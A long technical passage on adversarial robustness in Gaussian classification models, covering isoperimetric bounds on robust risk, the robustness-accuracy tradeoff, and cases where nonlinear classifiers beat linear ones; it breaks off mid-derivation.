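The last classifier has the same standard risk as the second, to three decimals, but a much higher robust risk. Its two extra cuts are near 0, where the density is 0.242 at each cut, compared with 0.018 at −3.2 and 0.040 at −2.8. The two labels are almost equally likely near 0, so swapping them there adds little standard risk, but the extra boundary puts a lot of data within the adversary's reach.

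The formula is inaccurate when cuts are very close together. For example, two slivers a hundredth apart expose almost the same inputs, which the sum counts twice. The theorem below therefore has a condition on the width of the intervals.

Adding boundary therefore reduces robust risk only if it lowers standard risk by more than ε times the density along the added boundary. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, one cut already gives the lowest possible standard risk, so extra cuts cannot lower it. Other distributions can have a Bayes classifier with a longer or curved boundary, and there the extra boundary may lower standard risk enough to reduce robust risk.

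### A theorem about nearly optimal classifiers

To make "nearly linear" precise, Dobriban and colleagues use the Gaussian deficit. Write γ(S) for the probability of a set S on the line under a standard Gaussian. The Gaussian deficit is

γ*(S) = the smallest value of γ(S Δ H) over all half-lines H,

where S Δ H contains the points that belong to S or to H but not to both. The deficit is 0 for a half-line and can never exceed ½, because the empty set and the whole line count as limiting cases of half-lines.

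The two classes are centred at μ and −μ, so we must shift each region before measuring it with a standard Gaussian. Errors on positive inputs fall in S₋, which becomes S₋ − μ, and errors on negative inputs fall in S₊, which becomes S₊ + μ. For the classifier with the extra interval from −3.2 to −2.8, the deficit of S₊ + μ is 0.022, the probability of the interval under the negative class. The deficit of S₋ − μ is only 0.00006, because positive inputs almost never fall that far left.

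Theorem 4.3 applies to the two-Gaussian model in one dimension, under three conditions:

- Each decision region is a union of intervals.
- All the cuts lie between −M and M.
- ε is less than half the width of every interval.

Let τ = ε exp(−(M + μ)ε − ε²/2), which is slightly less than ε when ε is small. Then

R_rob ≥ R_Bay + κτ [π γ*(S₋ − μ)² + (1 − π) γ*(S₊ + μ)²],

where R_Bay is the Bayes risk and κ is a positive constant that does not depend on the classifier. The paper gives no value for κ. Dobriban and colleagues conclude that a classifier with complicated regions, such as a deep network, must be essentially linear to be even approximately optimal, so its expressivity brings no clear benefit here.

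The proof starts by turning the approximate boundary formula into a guaranteed lower bound. Suppose an interval begins at a and the adversary extends it by ε. Across the new strip, the logarithm of the Gaussian density falls by at most |a|ε + ε²/2, so the strip has a probability of at least ε φ(a) exp(−|a|ε − ε²/2). The width condition prevents strips from overlapping, so we can add them up. After the shift by μ, no endpoint is further than M + μ from 0, and the result is

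R_rob ≥ R_std + τ [p(t₁) + p(t₂) + …].

The next step compares the boundary with the least boundary possible. Let I(a) be the density at the end of a half-line that has probability a under a standard Gaussian. For example, I(0.159) = 0.242. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, any region with probability a has densities at its endpoints that sum to at least I(a). Call the excess the region's waste, and let W be the average waste of the two shifted regions, weighted by class share. If a is the share of positive inputs that the classifier mislabels and b the share of negative inputs, this gives

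R_rob ≥ R_std + τ [π I(a) + (1 − π) I(b)] + τW.

This is inequality (14) in the paper. The classifier with the extra interval from −3.2 to −2.8 has a boundary sum of 0.299. Any regions with the same error rates must have a boundary sum of at least 0.252, and the remaining 0.047 is waste.

A region with little waste must be close to a half-line. *On the isoperimetric deficit in Gauss space* (2011) quantifies this, and Dobriban and colleagues use the result to show that the waste is at least a constant times the squared deficit. They then drop the unavoidable part of the boundary cost and replace R_std with the smaller R_Bay to get the theorem.

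### Why the stated inequality is too weak

To test the theorem, we need some idea of the size of κ. Barchiesi, Brancolini and Julin (2014), in *Sharp dimension free quantitative estimates for the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*, point out that the constant in the 2011 result depends on the dimension and on the probability of the region. *Robust dimension free isoperimetry in Gaussian space* (2012) had already removed the dependence on dimension, at the price of a weaker rate. Barchiesi and colleagues recover the best rate with an explicit constant. In the notation used here, their result implies

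γ*(S)² ≤ 96π (1 + s²) exp(−s²/2) × waste of S,

where s is the endpoint of the half-line (−∞, s] with the same probability as S. The factor that depends on s never exceeds 1.22, so κ = 1/366 works for every region. This confirms that a universal constant exists, though Barchiesi and colleagues say that theirs is not the best possible.

One example shows that κ can be at most about 3.3. The region of all points beyond ±0.43 has a total probability of two thirds, a waste of 0.364 and a deficit of one third, so κ can be no larger than 0.364 × 9.

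Even with κ = 3.3, the theorem implies only that the robust risk of the classifier with the extra interval from −3.2 to −2.8 exceeds the Bayes risk by at least 0.00005. The actual difference is 0.042.

A better constant would not solve the main problem, which is that the theorem compares robust risk with the Bayes risk. With equal class shares, the best robust risk is Φ(ε − μ), which exceeds the Bayes risk by about εφ(μ). No classifier can get closer than that. The factor τ is also about ε, so the two cancel. Even for the optimal robust classifier, all that the theorem implies as ε shrinks is that

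average squared deficit ≤ φ(μ)/κ.

With μ = 1, the right-hand side is between 0.07 and 89, depending on κ. A squared deficit can't exceed 0.25, so for most of that range the bound rules nothing out. Even with the largest conceivable κ, it only limits the deficit to about 0.27, while the optimal robust classifier is exactly linear and has a deficit of 0.

The bound becomes informative when the classes are far apart, because φ(μ) is then tiny. At μ = 5 with κ = 1/366, it limits the deficit to about 0.023. But for classes that overlap as much as those in the examples here, it does not show that a good robust classifier is nearly linear.

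### Keeping the term that the theorem drops

Inequality (14) is strong enough because it still includes the error near the decision boundary that no classifier can avoid. The following derivation is new, though all its parts come from the proofs already described.

Replace the two decision regions by half-lines with the same error rates a and b, as in the isoperimetric proof of Theorem 4.1. If we extend a half-line of probability a by ε, its probability becomes a + εI(a), with an error of order ε². The sum

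R_std + τ [π I(a) + (1 − π) I(b)]

is therefore the robust risk of the two half-lines, again up to order ε². Trimming them to a single cut, as before, gives a linear classifier that does no worse, so the sum is at least R*_rob − Kε², where R*_rob is the lowest possible robust risk and K is about 0.4(M + μ) + 0.12 for small ε. Substituting this into (14) gives

τW ≤ (R_rob − R*_rob) + Kε².

Dividing by τ, which is close to ε, shows that the waste is at most about (R_rob − R*_rob)/ε + Kε. If ε is small and the gap to the best robust risk is small compared with ε, the waste must be small. The deficits must then be small too, since κ times the average squared deficit is at most W.

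For example, take μ = 1, equal class shares, ε = 0.01 and cuts between −3.2 and 3.2. If a classifier's robust risk is within 0.0001 of the minimum, its waste is at most 0.029. This rules out swapping the labels between −0.03 and 0.03, which would waste 0.48. But with κ = 1/366, a waste of 0.029 gives no bound on the deficit, so the result for the deficit describes what happens in the limit and is not a useful numerical guarantee.

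The derivation requires the conditions of Theorem 4.3, including the restriction to one dimension. The isoperimetric part extends to higher dimensions. Barchiesi and colleagues show that small waste also forces the boundary there to be nearly flat, on average, where the Gaussian density is high. The expansion by ε is harder to extend, because a curved surface grows or shrinks as the adversary moves it outward. *Stability for the Brunn-Minkowski and Riesz rearrangement inequalities* (2015) uses the quantitative isoperimetric inequality to derive a sharper inequality for expanded sets in Gaussian space. That looks like a natural way to extend the theorem, and perhaps to remove the width condition.

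### Any number of dimensions

We can avoid boundaries altogether. A classifier's standard risk never exceeds its robust risk, so

R_std − R_Bay ≤ (R_rob − R*_rob) + (R*_rob − R_Bay).

The first bracket is the gap to the best robust risk. For equal class shares and an ℓ2 adversary, the second bracket is Φ(ε − ‖μ‖) − Φ(−‖μ‖), which is at most 0.4ε. If ε and the gap are both small, the classifier's standard risk must be close to the Bayes risk. The classifier can then disagree with the Bayes classifier, which is linear for this Gaussian data, on only a small share of the data, mostly where the two labels are almost equally likely.

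This argument doesn't require intervals or a limit on where the boundary lies, and it works in 784 dimensions as well as in one. However, the second bracket weakens the result. With ‖μ‖ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the argument does not rule out a classifier whose robust risk is within 0.001 of the minimum but that disagrees with the Bayes half-space on 16% of inputs.

The fixed shift, which moves the two clouds towards each other, removes the second bracket. Any classifier's robust risk is at least its error on the shifted clouds, and the lowest possible robust risk is the Bayes risk of those clouds. Subtracting one from the other gives

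R_rob − R*_rob ≥ (error on the shifted clouds) − (Bayes risk of the shifted clouds).

The right-hand side is the accuracy the classifier loses on the shifted clouds by disagreeing with the optimal robust half-space. For a given loss, a classifier can disagree on the most data by swapping labels in a thin slab around the boundary, where each mistake reduces accuracy least. In the example with ‖μ‖ = 1, ε = 0.1 and a gap of 0.001, the slab extends 0.065 on each side and contains 3.1% of the original inputs. A classifier this close to optimal therefore agrees with the half-space on at least 96.9% of the original inputs, in any number of dimensions.

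This bound can't be made much tighter. Moving a linear classifier's threshold from 0 to 0.09 also raises robust risk by 0.001, and it changes the label of 2.2% of inputs, which is most of the disagreement the bound allows.

This argument is also a new derivation from the earlier material. It applies whenever the fixed shift proves that a linear classifier is optimal, even if ε is not small. The bound weakens as ε approaches ‖μ‖, because the shifted clouds then almost coincide and even poor classifiers have robust risk close to the minimum.

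The robust risk from points near the boundary still matters, because the fixed shift measures only how much data a classifier labels differently and misses small wiggles in the boundary. With μ = 1 and ε = 0.01, swapping the labels between −0.03 and 0.03 raises standard risk by 0.0002 but robust risk by 0.0051. The fixed shift accounts for only about 0.0002 of the increase in robust risk, and inequality (14) accounts for most of the rest.

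### Close to the Bayes boundary

For other distributions, the argument from standard risk shows that a good robust classifier under small perturbations must be close to the Bayes classifier, even if the Bayes classifier is far from linear. Here, closeness means that the two disagree on only a small share of inputs. The distance between their decision regions is a stricter measure because it also detects a small mislabeled region far from the main boundary.

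Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, showed that this distance goes to zero on bounded parts of the space as ε does. Under additional assumptions, they obtained a rate of ε^(1/(d + 2)) in d dimensions. This rate is almost uninformative in high dimensions. For example, it equals 0.994 when ε = 0.01 and d = 784.

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds the distance between the optimal robust classifier's region and the Bayes region, at a rate in ε that does not depend on the dimension. The distance is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. These results hold on any bounded part of the space for an adversary limited in any norm, with a notion of smoothness suited to that norm. The main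 condition is that one class overtakes the other at a definite rate across the boundary, so there is no wide zone where the labels are tied. The constants depend on the data and typically grow only polynomially with the dimension.

To see where the two rates come from, suppose the optimal robust classifier's "+" region extends a distance D beyond the Bayes region. Relabeling a ball of radius r inside the protruding part as "−" corrects more errors than it creates, and the net reduction in error per unit of volume is proportional to D. But the ball's boundary exposes nearby points to the adversary, which adds error per unit of volume proportional to ε/r. Since the classifier is optimal, the reduction can't exceed the added error, so D is at most a constant times ε/r.

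Near a corner, the only ball sure to fit has a radius proportional to D, so D² is at most proportional to ε. Near a smooth boundary, a ball of fixed radius fits, apart from a technical adjustment, so D is at most proportional to ε.

The two-Gaussian model shows that the smooth rate is the best possible. If a fifth of inputs are positive and ‖μ‖ = 1, the Bayes threshold is 0.693. The optimal robust threshold is 0.700 at ε = 0.01 and 0.770 at ε = 0.1, which are shifts of 0.70ε and 0.77ε. With correlated noise, the boundary can also tilt. The distance between the original and tilted hyperplanes grows without limit, so the theorem can only hold on bounded regions.

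Morris and colleagues argue that a sufficiently flexible family of classifiers contains classifiers that are both robust and accurate, and that earlier incompatibility results concerned simple families. This is compatible with what Dobriban and colleagues conclude about capacity, although the two conclusions sound like opposites. Flexibility is useful when the Bayes boundary has a shape that a simple family can't represent, but it isn't needed when the boundary is straight.

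### A deep network that draws a half-space

A deep network can still be used on Gaussian data. Even with millions of parameters, its decision boundary can be almost flat, and its robust risk is then almost as low as that of a linear classifier. The limits apply to the network's decision regions, however many parameters or layers it has.

Even those regions need to resemble half-spaces only where data are likely to fall. In one dimension with μ = 1, changing the optimal classifier to output "+" between −8 and −7 raises its robust risk at ε = 0.1 by less than one billionth.

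In high dimensions, the unconstrained part of the space can include the class means. A Gaussian input in 784 dimensions with noise variance 1 in each coordinate typically lies at a distance of about 28 from its class mean, and almost never closer than 20. A network could assign the label "−" to every point within 20 of the positive class mean, follow the optimal hyperplane everywhere else, and still have almost exactly the lowest possible robust risk.

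## If a linear classifier is best, why do robustness and accuracy still conflict?

For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the most accurate classifier and the most robust one are both half-spaces, but they can be different half-spaces. Each risk has only one minimiser, apart from changes with probability zero, so when the half-spaces differ, no classifier of any kind minimises both risks. A richer model family cannot remove this robustness-accuracy tradeoff because both optima are already linear.

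The half-spaces differ in position if one class is rarer than the other, and in direction if the adversary's norm is a poor match for the data.

### When one class is rare

In the earlier example, a fifth of inputs are positive, ‖μ‖ = 1 and an ℓ2 adversary has radius 0.5. The best threshold along μ is 0.69 for standard risk and 1.39 for robust risk.

| Cut | Standard risk | Robust risk | Unaltered positives missed |
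|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (Bayes) | 0.112 | 0.208 | 38% |
| 1.00 | 0.118 | 0.192 | 50% |
| 1.39 (optimal robust) | 0.137 | 0.186 | 65% |
| None, always "−" | 0.200 | 0.200 | 100% |

At the Bayes cut, the two classes have equal density once we weight them by their shares, so a tiny move in either direction leaves standard risk almost unchanged. Under attack, the effect of a move depends on the densities half a unit to each side of the cut. Moving the cut slightly to the right exposes positive inputs near 1.19, where their weighted density is 0.078, and protects negative inputs near 0.19, where theirs is 0.157. The move therefore protects twice as many inputs as it exposes. Moving further right continues to protect more inputs than it exposes until the cut reaches 1.39, where the two densities are equal.

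Under attack, the most accurate classifier does worse than one that always predicts "−". The optimal robust classifier does slightly better than the constant one, but it misses 65% of positives even without an attack.

The conflict disappears if we average the error rates of the two classes instead of counting all errors equally, as we might when positives are rare and missing one therefore matters more. Averaging is the same as setting π to one half, which makes the best cut 0 with or without an adversary. Even when all errors count equally, the conflict is much smaller if the imbalance is mild. With a 40:60 split, switching to the optimal robust cut raises standard risk by 0.005 and lowers robust risk by 0.003.

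### The Pareto frontier

We can plot every classifier as a point, with robust risk on one axis and standard risk on the other. The Pareto frontier is the set of points where neither risk can fall without the other rising. Dobriban and colleagues plotted this frontier for the same example. It consists of the cuts from 0.69 to 1.39, and any cut outside that range has higher robust and standard risk than some cut inside it.

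Moving the cut from 0.69 to 1.00 achieves three quarters of the possible reduction in robust risk and adds only a quarter of the standard risk that the full reduction would add. The last quarter of the reduction accounts for the rest of the increase, because robust risk is nearly flat close to its minimum while standard risk keeps rising.

The frontier applies to every model because, by Lemma 4.2, for any classifier some cut along μ does at least as well on both risks. For example, a network with a standard risk of 0.118 cannot have a robust risk below 0.192. Dobriban and colleagues stress that neither more data nor more computing power changes this limit.

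### When the adversary's norm does not fit the data

In this example, the classes are equally common, so the best threshold is always 0. The data have one strong coordinate with mean ±1 and 100 weak coordinates with mean ±0.1, all with noise variance 1. An ℓ∞ adversary can change each coordinate by up to 0.2.

The sum of the weak coordinates divided by 10, which we call s, has mean ±1 and variance 1, so it is exactly as informative as the strong coordinate. The Bayes classifier relies on both equally and has a standard risk of 0.079. But the adversary can move s by 2, enough to shift its mean from 1 to −1, and can move the strong coordinate by only 0.2. The robust risk of the Bayes classifier is therefore 0.556, which is worse than random guessing.

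The soft-thresholding rule, which is optimal against an ℓ∞ adversary, gives zero weight to every coordinate whose mean is smaller than the radius, so here it uses only the strong coordinate. Its standard risk is twice as high, at 0.159, but its robust risk is only 0.212.

An ℓ2 adversary creates the same kind of conflict if some coordinates are noisier than others. In the earlier example with means of ±0.75 and ±4 and noise variances of 0.25 and 4, the optimal robust classifier cut the risk under attack from 10.8% to 5.2% but raised the standard risk from 0.6% to 1.2%. Kumano shows that this loss of accuracy persists even with unlimited data whenever the mean has components in directions with different noise variances.

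Bhagoji and colleagues attribute the conflict to a mismatch between the noise and the adversary's norm, which measure the size of a change differently. The noise determines which changes are hard to detect statistically, while the norm determines which changes the adversary can make. If the set of allowed changes has the same shape as the noise, the same classifier is optimal at every radius.

The optimal weights are Σ⁻¹(μ − z), so with equal class shares and some signal left after the attack, there is no tradeoff precisely when the adversary's best shift z points along μ. This is always true for an ℓ2 adversary when the noise is equally strong in every direction. It can also be true for an ℓ∞ adversary if all the non-zero means have the same size, as in the earlier example with 100 coordinates of mean ±0.3, where equal weights were best for both risks.

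### Capacity can soften the conflict slightly

Lemma 4.2 covers ℓ2 adversaries when the noise is equal in every direction. The following new calculation shows that the lemma does not extend to the ℓ∞ example with 100 weak coordinates.

A linear compromise is to answer "+" when x₁ + 0.316s > 0, where x₁ is the strong coordinate. Its standard risk is 0.105 and its robust risk is 0.322. No linear classifier with an equal or lower standard risk has a lower robust risk. A nonlinear classifier that clips s to the range from −1 to 1, and answers "+" when x₁ plus half the clipped value is positive, has the same standard risk of 0.105 but a robust risk of 0.318.

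So a nonlinear classifier can offer a better compromise than any linear one, although the gain here is only 0.004. The lowest standard risk and lowest robust risk are unchanged, and no classifier achieves both.

### Robust and non-robust features

The best-known model of the tradeoff, from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), also combines one strong feature with many weak ones. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. The other d features are Gaussian with variance 1 and mean η times the label, where η is small.

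When p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average of the weak features predicts the label with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 95% for the first feature. But an ℓ∞ adversary with radius 0.06 can reverse the mean of every weak feature, which reduces the same classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. The first feature keeps its sign under this attack because changing it would take a perturbation of at least 1. Tsipras and colleagues therefore call the first feature robust and the others non-robust.

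Their Theorem 2.1 holds for any classifier and any ℓ∞ radius of at least 2η. If the standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the right-hand side is 19δ. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

Suppose the adversary makes the weak features of every positive input look negative. Most of these inputs still have a first feature of +1, so they look exactly like the 5% of unaltered negative inputs whose first feature is wrong. The classifier cannot tell the two groups apart, so whenever it classifies an attacked positive correctly, it misclassifies an unaltered negative that looks the same. The attacked positives are 19 times as common as these negatives, so each percentage point of standard error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. For inputs whose first feature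 is wrong, each point of standard error allows at most 1/19 of a point.

Using only the first feature gives 95% accuracy with and without the attack, and no classifier has higher robust accuracy. The theorem limits robust accuracy to at most 95% for any classifier whose standard accuracy is above 95%. Classifiers with standard accuracy of 95% or less can't exceed that limit either, because an attack never increases accuracy. The most accurate classifier is also linear, because the log-odds of the label are a weighted sum of the features, so the conflict is again between two linear classifiers.

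Morris and colleagues describe the result as one about linear classifiers, but the theorem is not restricted to them. This matters for the question of capacity because a deep network might escape a limit that applied only to linear classifiers.

Tsipras and colleagues also looked for this pattern in real data by training linear classifiers on MNIST digits. Ordinary training gave weight to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, whereas adversarial training gave them none. Ordinary training on the strongly correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier. Adding pixels with weaker correlations raised accuracy but reduced robustness.

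### Should an attack count if the likely label changes?

Suggala and colleagues argue that the tradeoff results from a poor definition of an attack. They count only perturbations that leave a reference classifier's answer unchanged. They also exclude inputs on which the classifier disagreed with the reference before any perturbation, because those are ordinary errors. They prove (Theorem 1) that if the reference is the Bayes classifier, any classifier minimising standard risk plus any multiple of this new adversarial risk is also a Bayes classifier.

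In the example with a fifth of inputs positive, this definition reverses the ranking of the two classifiers. The Bayes cut at 0.69 has an adversarial risk of zero because it is the reference. The cut at 1.39 now has an adversarial risk of 0.038, because the adversary can push inputs from just above 1.39 to just below it without crossing the reference cut.

The better definition depends on what the label describes. Suppose an adversary moves a positive input from 0.8 to 0.4, where 64% of natural inputs are negative. If the label describes the altered input, as when someone redraws a 3 until it becomes an 8, then "−" may now be the right answer. If the label describes where the input came from, it stays positive, just as a fraudulent payment is still fraudulent after someone alters it to look ordinary. In the two-Gaussian model, the label describes where the input came from, because the model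 fixes the label first and the adversary then changes only the input.

The new definition also assigns the Bayes classifier zero adversarial risk in the example with 100 weak coordinates, which is odd because the classifier fails on more than half of inputs under attack. We could choose a reference classifier that ignores the weak coordinates, as a person looking at a picture might. But that reference is less accurate than the Bayes classifier, and Suggala and colleagues acknowledge that a tradeoff then returns. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this may happen in practice. People score below machines on some image benchmarks, possibly because the machines use brittle features that people ignore.

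Suggala and colleagues use Gaussian examples to show that high accuracy does not guarantee robustness, even under the new definition. In one example, only a few coordinates carry any signal, but the classifier also puts a tiny weight on each of many irrelevant ones. With ‖μ‖ = 3 and 10,000 irrelevant coordinates, each with weight ±0.01, the standard risk rises only from 0.13% to 0.22%. Yet an ℓ∞ adversary with radius 0.18 can fool the classifier on almost every input by changing only the irrelevant coordinates, which the reference classifier ignores. In a related example, the irrelevant coordinates are always zero in the data, so ordinary gradient descent leaves their random initial weights unchanged. Training can therefore reach the best possible accuracy and still leave the classifier vulnerable.

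Another example from the same paper shows how a restricted model family can cause vulnerability. All coordinates are equally informative, but the classifier may use only half of them. The adversary pushes that half towards the wrong class and the other half the opposite way, which changes the classifier's output but not the reference's. A family that could use every coordinate would avoid the problem, so capacity helps here, although the better classifier is still linear.

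### Margins and separated classes

The tradeoff can also disappear under the usual definition of robust risk if the data have a margin, meaning that some Bayes classifier gives the same answer everywhere within ε of almost every input. Under this condition, Theorem 3 of Suggala and colleagues shows that minimising robust risk over all classifiers produces a Bayes classifier.

Noisy labels don't necessarily make robustness and accuracy conflict. In one test case, inputs are spread evenly over two squares with a gap of width 2 between them. The label is "+" with probability 0.7 in one square and 0.3 in the other, so 30% of the labels go against the majority in their square. Linear classifiers were trained on 100,000 examples against ℓ∞ adversaries of different strengths. Standard risk stayed at its minimum of 0.3 up to a radius of 1, because the boundary still fitted inside the gap. Beyond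 that radius, it could rise.

Their Theorem 4 states that the margin is necessary to avoid a tradeoff, but only when the objective is standard risk plus λ times the increase in risk under attack, and λ is large enough. Robust risk is the case λ = 1. Two equally common Gaussians with equal noise have no margin, yet the Bayes classifier still minimises robust risk against an ℓ2 adversary. With ‖μ‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5, λ must exceed about 2.3 before always predicting the same class beats the Bayes classifier. Without a margin, a tradeoff at λ = 1 is therefore possible but not guaranteed.

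Yang and colleagues argue from their measurements of image datasets that a margin separates the classes of real images, so a classifier should be able to be both accurate and robust. They also object to the model of Tsipras and colleagues because its classes are not separated and its theorem applies only when the attack radius is at least 2η, whereas typical attacks on images are small compared with the distance between classes.

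This comparison mixes two quantities. In the model, η is how far the mean of each feature shifts, while the image measurements are distances between individual examples. Samples from heavily overlapping Gaussians can also look well separated. If we draw 25,000 inputs from each class in the example with 100 weak coordinates, the chance that any positive input lies within an ℓ∞ distance of 1 of any negative one is less than one in 10²⁰. An adversary with radius 0.2 can only confuse pairs that are at most 0.4 apart, and the sample almost certainly contains none. But no classifier has a robust risk below 0.212 on new data.

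Two random inputs are rarely close in ℓ∞ distance, because this distance is the largest difference over all 101 coordinates and the inputs nearly always differ a lot in at least one. Yang and colleagues argue that close pairs, if they exist, are too rare to appear in the test sets, but the Gaussian example shows that a severe tradeoff can occur even when close pairs are that rare.

For more direct evidence, Suggala and colleagues cite user studies of human judgement by Sharif and colleagues, which suggest that CIFAR-10 photographs lack a margin for ℓ∞ changes larger than about 0.1. Suggala and colleagues consider it an open question whether the photographs have a margin at the smaller radii that experiments normally use.

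### Is the conflict seen in practice inherent?

Trained networks do lose accuracy when they become more robust. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 43.5% but lowered standard accuracy from 93.8% to 83.5%. The adversarially trained network still classified 99.8% of its unaltered training images correctly. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict comes from current training methods, which either let the network's output change too sharply around the data or generalise poorly, and is not inherent. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Adding it to adversarial training on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, raised standard accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.2% to 57.9%.

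Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST, but the benefit shrank and then became a loss as they added more. Poor generalisation does not obviously explain this pattern, because networks usually generalise better with more data. If it were the whole cause, we would expect the loss to shrink as the dataset grows. However, the experiments stopped at the size of the existing datasets, so the trend might reverse with more data.

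Recent papers still disagree about the cause. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that robustness often reduces accuracy in practice and links the conflict to the features a model learns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, restates the argument based on many weak features, but claims only that some distributions have a tradeoff. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) recounts an objection by Stutz and colleagues, who dispute that robustness and accuracy conflict in general and distinguish altered inputs that still look like natural data from those that do not.

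The bounds that Morris and colleagues proved suggest that robustness and accuracy conflict only slightly when ε is small, because the optimal robust boundary then stays close to the Bayes boundary. The two-Gaussian examples are consistent with this. With a fifth of inputs positive, the optimal robust classifier loses 0.025 in standard accuracy at ε = 0.5 but only 0.0004 at ε = 0.1. In the example with 100 weak coordinates, it loses 0.08 at ε = 0.2 but only 0.0002 at ε = 0.01. How small ε must be depends on the data. In the second example, a radius of 0.2 is small compared with the noise in any one coordinate, but it is twice the mean of each weak coordinate, which is enough to make all the weak coordinates useless.

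The same paper describes a different kind of tradeoff. Nakkiran constructed a problem in which linear classifiers face a severe tradeoff between robustness and accuracy, and attributed it to the simplicity of the classifiers rather than to robustness itself.

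## On which Gaussian data does a nonlinear classifier win?

A nonlinear classifier can be more robust than every linear one if the two classes have different variances, if a class consists of several clusters, or if the adversary can overwrite a few coordinates completely. Each case violates one assumption of the results for two Gaussians. The gain ranges from a moderate reduction in robust risk to nearly perfect classification where linear classifiers do no better than chance.

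### Classes with different variances

Suppose two equally common Gaussian classes on the real line both have mean 0, but the narrow class has variance 1 and the wide class has variance 9. Inputs far from 0 on either side are more likely to come from the wide class, so the Bayes classifier labels inputs between −1.57 and 1.57 as narrow and all others as wide. A linear classifier has only one threshold, so it can separate the classes on one side of 0 but not on both.

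Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, derived the optimal robust classifier for any two equally common Gaussians on the line with different variances. When the means are equal, the "narrow" region runs from −m to m, where

narrow density at m − ε = wide density at m + ε.

Moving the best cut slightly protects as many inputs as it exposes, as with unequal class shares. For ε = 0.1, this gives m = 1.70.

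| Classifier | Standard risk | Robust risk at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single cut, at 1.70 | 0.380 | 0.390 |
| Bayes interval, ±1.57 | 0.258 | 0.282 |
| Optimal robust interval, ±1.70 | 0.259 | 0.281 |

The second cut nearly doubles the risk the adversary adds, from 0.011 to 0.021, but it lowers standard risk by 0.120, so total risk under attack falls by 0.110.

The best interval has lower robust risk than the best single cut at every radius ε, though the gap shrinks as ε grows. By symmetry, the interval's two cuts reduce the risk equally, so the best interval beats a coin toss by twice as much as the best single cut does. At ε = 1, the robust risk is 0.432 for the interval and 0.466 for the single cut.

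To prove that nothing beats the interval, Pydi and Jog match inputs that the adversary can confuse, which again gives a lower bound of half the matched share. One fixed shift cannot produce the right pairs here, because the adversary pushes narrow inputs outwards and wide inputs inwards on both sides of 0. They therefore split the line into pieces and match each piece separately. For ε = 0.1, the pairs on the right-hand side are as follows:

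- Narrow inputs beyond 1.60 pair with wide inputs exactly 0.2 further out. There are always enough of these because the wide class has the thicker tail.
- Narrow inputs between 1.08 and 1.60 pair, in order, with wide inputs between 1.08 and 1.80. Partners are never more than 0.2 apart.
- Wide inputs between 0 and 1.08 pair with narrow inputs at the same place.

The left side mirrors the right. The pairs cover 56.1% of each class, and half of that, 0.281, is the robust risk of the interval.

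The same pairs show that the optimal classifier is unique, though the paper does not make this argument. A classifier reaches the bound only if it makes exactly one robust error in each pair and none outside the pairs. Every point beyond 1.80 has some unpaired wide inputs, so the classifier must answer "wide" everywhere beyond 1.70. Every point up to 1.08 has some unpaired narrow inputs, so it must answer "narrow" up to 1.18.

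That leaves the gap from 1.18 to 1.70. If the "narrow" region ends inside this gap, the adversary can push the wide member of the next pair into the "narrow" region, because partners there are less than 0.2 apart. That input is then an error, so the narrow member must be safe, which forces the "narrow" region to extend a little further. This continues until the region reaches 1.70, so only the labels of the two cut points can be chosen freely.

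The optimal robust classifier is not always unique. For example, if two equally common Gaussians have the same variance and the adversary can make them coincide, always answering "+" and always answering "−" are both optimal.

The advantage of a nonlinear classifier grows with the number of coordinates. Suppose each of 100 coordinates has variance 1 in the narrow class and 9 in the wide class. Along any one direction, the data have the same distribution as in the one-dimensional case, so the best linear classifier still has a robust risk of 0.390 at ε = 0.1. But narrow inputs lie about 10 from the origin and wide inputs about 30. A classifier that labels inputs narrow when they lie within 18 of the origin has a robust risk below 0.1%, even against an ℓ2 adversary with radius 5, against which the best linear classifier does little better than guessing.

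### Several clusters per class

*Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) studies data in which each class is a collection of Gaussian clusters. Of the K equally common clusters, K₁ are positive and K₂ are negative. The cluster centres are perpendicular unit vectors, so any two are √2 apart. The noise has variance α²/D in each of the D coordinates, so a noise vector has a typical length of α, but its component in any fixed direction is typically only about α/√D.

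Their Proposition 1 states that, at an ℓ2 radius of √2/2 (about 0.707), every classifier has a robust risk of at least min(K₁, K₂)/K. This bound follows from pairing each cluster of the smaller class with a different cluster of the larger one. The adversary can make the two clusters in a pair coincide by moving both to the midpoint between their centres, which is 0.707 from each. Every classifier therefore fails on at least half of the inputs in these pairs. With 12 positive and 8 negative clusters, the bound is 0.4, which a classifier can achieve by always answering "+".

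Proposition 2 shows that the Bayes classifier is robust at smaller radii, up to nearly 0.707, if the noise in each direction is small. In that case, it essentially gives each point the label of the nearest cluster centre.

For example, with 12 and 8 clusters, D = 2,000 and α = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.022 in any direction. A direct calculation shows that the nearest-centre rule withstands an attack of radius 0.6 on all but about one input in 100,000. The general bound in Proposition 2 guarantees 99% robust accuracy on the same data only up to a radius of about 0.45.

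A linear classifier does much worse. Ignore the noise, and suppose a classifier with weights w of length 1 and threshold c keeps every centre on the correct side, at least r from the boundary. Then w·μₖ − c ≥ r for each positive centre and c − w·μₖ ≥ r for each negative one. Averaging over each class and adding the results gives w·(m₊ − m₋) ≥ 2r, where m₊ and m₋ are the class means. So r is at most half the distance between the class means. Since the centres are perpendicular, this distance is √(1/K₁ + 1/K₂), and

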